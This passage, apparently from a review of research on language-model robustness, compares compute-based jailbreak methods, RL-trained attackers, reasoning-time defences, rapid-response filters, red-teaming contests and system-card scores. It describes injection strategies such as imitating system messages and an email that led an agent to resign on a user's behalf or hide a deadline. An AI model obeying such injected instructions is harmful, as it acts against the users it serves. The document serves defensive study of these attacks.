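and add up the passes through the target, the judge and any attacker model. This puts very different attacks on one scale. Trying a ready-made template, such as a role-play frame or an encoding, takes one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR also needs an attacker model to rewrite the prompt. Each step of GCG evaluates 128 candidate strings, which for a target with 7 billion weights comes to roughly 180 trillion operations.

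The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of 200 HarmBench requests. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
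| After supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| After preference optimisation | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed for GCG attacks rose 20-fold, but the compute needed for template attacks rose only 2.8-fold. The smaller increase matters more because attackers can choose their method. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7B model within ten attempts.

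Neither figure measures robustness alone. The 7B model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest, so each GCG step uses far more compute even if the model is no harder to fool. The compute for a template includes a judge that stays the same size, so the total grows more slowly than the target model does. Howe and colleagues largely avoid this problem by dividing the attacker's compute by the target's pretraining compute.

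For Tulu 3, the later stages of training undid some of the protection from supervised fine-tuning. Within ten attempts, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after reinforcement learning. These stages were general training rather than adversarial training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation overfitted to data containing few attacks, and that the simple right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning did little to reinforce careful refusals. They did not test either explanation.

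Reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3-4B more resistant to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another. Its developers trained a version called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL on attacks in ordinary language. This lowered PAIR's success rate within ten attempts from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Protection also varied by subject. Template attacks took about five times as much compute to reach the halfway point for requests about harassment as for requests about cybercrime.

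All these results come from attackers limited to ten queries per request. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that the attack had succeeded on fewer than half of the requests after ten queries. The limit is especially severe for GCG, which could try about 1,300 strings in ten steps, whereas a full search evaluates hundreds of thousands. By the researchers' formula, the 399.7 trillion operations for the 7B model are enough for only about two steps. Many of the successful attacks on that model must therefore have used a barely optimised suffix, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would withstand a long search.

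An attacker can also run the compute-heavy optimisation on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on one open model and used them on another, Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests, only those where Qwen3-8B was most vulnerable, and further optimisation on the first model did not raise the rate much.

### Training an attacker in stages

The smooth curves for GCG might suggest that more compute always helps the attacker. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can instead spend a great deal and learn nothing if every attack fails. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group of K attacks contains both a success and a failure. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance is

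1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attacks per group, about one group in 13 gives the attacker something to learn from when s is 1%, and about one in 1,250 when s is 0.01%.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, how an attacker spent its compute mattered more than having a strong target to practise on. They trained an attacker with 4 billion weights against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. When they trained directly against either model with RL-Hammer or PISmith, the attacker never succeeded. They then used a series of targets, first the much weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna, and finally Terra, the most robust of the three. The final attacker succeeded against Terra on 18.3% of attempts, and within ten attempts in 45.0% of scenarios. When they left out Luna, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in only 1.6% of scenarios.

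The scenarios differ from those in which under 4% of GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6, so the two results cannot be compared directly. But a 4B-parameter attacker succeeded after training against a GPT-5.6 model, which suggests that the under-4% figure understates what a determined outsider could achieve.

Such an attacker also needs less compute per target when it is reused. Without further training, the one trained against Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of scenarios against GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 35.5% of scenarios at first and 82.3% after more training on that model. The extra training also helped against the next version, where the success rate was 73.9%. RL-Hammer's attackers often failed against models they had not trained on, so training against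 increasingly robust targets may teach more general strategies. Defenders could use the same method to produce attacks for adversarial training.

### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also spend compute after training by having the model reason longer before it answers. This requires no examples of attacks, but it uses extra compute on every request, including harmless ones. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested longer reasoning on o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, without adversarial training for the study's tasks.

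In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker filled that space with examples in which the answer to every problem was 42. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases, the success rate rose before it fell. For example, when the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, a model that hardly reasoned could not follow the pattern well enough to give that answer.

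Longer reasoning also helped in more realistic tests. In one, the model answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. In another, 40 human red-teamers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between were about the same. Longer reasoning thus roughly doubled the attackers' work, as the defence did in Ziegler's experiment with injury detection.

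An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often removed any sign of bad intent, turning the request into a general question that the model was allowed to answer. The grader still counted the answer as a success for the attacker because it was relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame unclear rules more than poor reasoning. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unusual input, but it cannot settle what the rule should be.

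Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. The researchers found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, and attacks using it succeeded more often. At most settings, the model was also more likely to fail on the 5% of inputs where it reasoned longest than on typical ones, apparently because it sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers might learn to cause these loops.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They held each model's reasoning to a fixed length by cutting it off or telling the model to continue. As that length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. It also leaked secret passwords less often, but refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed. The prompts in the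 injection test told the model not to follow other instructions, which again gave it a clear rule to apply.

These benefits depend on keeping the reasoning private. Wu and colleagues counted a response as a failure if its reasoning contained the secret or followed the injected instruction. By that measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful, and one 14B model's score on injections fell from about 90% to below 20%. This matters more when the attacker wants a secret, because a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked. A model that considers an injected instruction in its reasoning may still reject it in its answer.

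Longer reasoning can also help when a harmful request is hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a test in which the parts of a harmful goal were scattered through 16,000 tokens of text. GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% to 76% across three increasing levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, it usually failed to identify the harmful goal.

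Training and reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when an attacked input still resembles something from the model's training, so it adds more robustness to models that are already robust. The evidence comes from image-reading models, including some that had received adversarial training.

However, more reasoning effort helped a recent model only slightly against a strong attacker. Yin and colleagues ran their trained attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of reasoning effort. It succeeded within ten attempts in 48.4% of scenarios at low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. The attacker had trained only against the medium setting, so a version trained against high effort might succeed more often.

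## Finding and fixing attacks after release

A developer doesn't have to stop every attack before release if it can block new ones soon after they appear. An attacker spends time or money finding an attack, then profits each time it works. Suppose a prompt injection takes $5,000 of work to find and earns $1,000 a day from shopping agents. The attacker makes $25,000 if the developer blocks it after 30 days, but loses $2,000 if the developer blocks it after three, and then has little reason to look for another.

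Finding and fixing attacks after release works best against fraud and similar crimes, where attackers need many successes to make a profit. It protects much less against someone who needs to succeed only once, for example to get instructions for a weapon or to delete a company's files.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). In December, OpenAI released a security update after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process behind the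 update.

OpenAI first trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against the browser agent. Like the later GPT-Red, the attacker tests and revises drafts of an attack before it submits a final version. For each draft, a simulator gives it a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker can learn more from each failure than an outsider's attacker can.

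In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that were absent from OpenAI's human red-teaming and from outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of those attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. If outsiders start using a new technique, the company can imitate it and put it through the same process. The December update included a retrained model and stronger safeguards.

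The post doesn't report attack success rates or how long a fix takes, so readers can't judge whether the process is fast enough to make attacks unprofitable. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He thinks everyday users have reason to doubt that such browsers are worth the risk until the agents have much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. He and OpenAI agree that some attacks will keep working, but disagree about whether fixing them quickly makes the product safe enough to use in the meantime.

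Google DeepMind described a similar process earlier in 2025, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues. Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini, and trains the model on attacks this testing produces. One of the paper's lessons is that more capable models are not necessarily more secure.

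### How few examples a fix needs

A fast response is useful only if a developer can block a whole group of attacks after seeing one or two of them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was possible. The researchers had seen that relying on a defence to hold without updates could fail, because people broke circuit breakers, one of the strongest defences of the time, within hours of their release.

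The researchers gave the defender a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and requests written in a cipher. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model then summarised the strategy behind each example and wrote imitations for other harmful requests, 1,000 per strategy. The best of the five defences was a filter, fine-tuned on the imitations and harmless messages, that checks prompts before the main model receives them.

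Given one example of each attack strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind. The reduction was more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples used a Caesar cipher or ASCII code. A defence that searched for telltale patterns of characters also did well on the original strategies, but it lost much more of its protection on the altered ones.

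The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but the test may understate the increase because its harmless messages came from the same collection as those used in training. Generating more imitations per example helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. A developer can therefore use compute to make up for a shortage of real examples.

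The experiment is old and leaves out two difficult parts of the problem. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker searched for a way past the updated filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks after the model had replied. In practice, a developer may miss some and has to check whether reported ones are real. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company concluded that the model had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

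### What public contests show

Public contests let developers find attacks before criminals use them and show how quickly people find new ones. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest, with support from government institutes and AI companies.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings such as finance and healthcare. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of harmful behaviour in the contest.

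The paper's own success rates are higher because they are calculated per user session. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside data in 27.1%. The second figure matters more for agents such as Atlas, which spend much of their time reading text from strangers.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per setting, each model was broken in 20% to 60% of settings, and with ten, the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Many of the attacks followed a few familiar strategies, such as imitating a system message, imitating the model's reasoning, or pretending that a new session had begun. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of settings on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Such reuse helps attackers, as well as developers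 who can learn the strategy from a few examples.

The next contest was harder for the attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, an injected marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

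The participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, a success rate of about 3.2%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message to cause it. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off.

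For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks during the contest. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack could count again. The steady growth is therefore not evidence that participants kept finding new strategies. The models also stayed the same throughout, whereas a developer using rapid response would have been blocking attacks as they appeared.

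After the contest, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. The contest now has repeated rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection also co-sponsors a three-week bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that customers use.

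### How current models score

Developers publish robustness scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of the indirect ones. OpenAI trained Astra with a continuation of the GPT-Red approach and measured its robustness with GPT-Red's automated tests.

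GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. These scores accompany OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and appear in 鲍's news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

These figures are all averages over single queries. If every indirect injection had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on GPT-6 Sol and 330 on Astra.

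Astra's improvement looks smaller on attacks written by people. Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that is about a 3.5-fold improvement per attempt, whereas the failure rate per query fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own test. The scenarios differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier experiments, where models gained most against the kind of attacker they had trained with.

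OpenAI's jailbreak tests include a static set and an adaptive one. Attacker models wrote the static prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of these prompts, depending on the subject, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% to 59.0%. Sol's low scores are partly a result of how OpenAI chose the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, but the published scores combine both halves.

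In the adaptive test, attackers read the model's replies and change their approach over several messages. The model gets credit only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, so the result is useful evidence that robustness carried over to new attackers. GPT-6 Sol and Luna reportedly also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested, though OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much.

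Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the model's browser agent in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use. On Gray Swan's more general test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

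Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, using the same benchmark for 54 models. The rate was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

| Model | Attacks | How success is counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections, GPT-Red tests | Per query | 0.21% |
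| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections, GPT-Red tests | Per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections from past contests | Per scenario, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injections, Gray Swan test | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injections against a browser agent | Across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreaks about chemical weapons | One attempt | 5.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreaks about chemical weapons | One attempt | 1.4% |

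The table allows direct comparisons between models only within the first two rows and within the last two. The other rows differ in the attacks, the number of attempts and the agent's tasks. Even the two Gray Swan injection results may come from different collections of attacks, since the company adds new ones after each contest.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the model's task. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in one coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

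Measured success rates also depend on how success is defined. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to make it complete the attacker's. The stricter rule put the people at a disadvantage in the published comparison.

The original contest results and OpenAI's scores for jailbreaks over several messages came from attackers who adapted to the model they were attacking. GPT-Red can also revise its attacks against the model it is testing, but OpenAI used the same approach to train that model. The 1,810 contest attacks were adapted to earlier models and replayed against Astra without revision, so the 8.5% figure probably understates what the same people could do by attacking Astra directly.

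Another way to measure robustness is to time how long experts need to find a jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. They took about 10 minutes to find one on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The work covered complete systems, including filters, so training may account for only part of the increase.

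### Safeguards around the model

Developers add filters and monitoring so that an attack has to get past more than the model. If 1% of attacks beat the model and a filter misses 10% of those, only 0.1% succeed. The gain is often smaller, because a disguise that gets past the model may get past the filter too. Nasr and colleagues broke several published filters with adaptive attacks. After 200 attempts, the success rate against Opus 4.6's screen-controlling agent was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Filters can also block legitimate work. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are two forms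 of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology. Even when monitoring is too slow to stop an attack, it supplies the examples that rapid response needs.

Limits on what an agent may do reduce the damage when an attack gets past both the model and the filters. An Atlas agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't transfer money, however persuasive the injection. Other limits require the user's approval before a purchase or an email. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. These tests measured mistakes in general, not only those caused by injections, and the policy was a set of instructions that the model could fail to follow. A limit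 enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it makes the agent less useful. Approval requests also give little protection if the user accepts them all without reading them. Since February 2026, ChatGPT has also shown an "Elevated Risk" label before some risky actions, such as opening external links, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).
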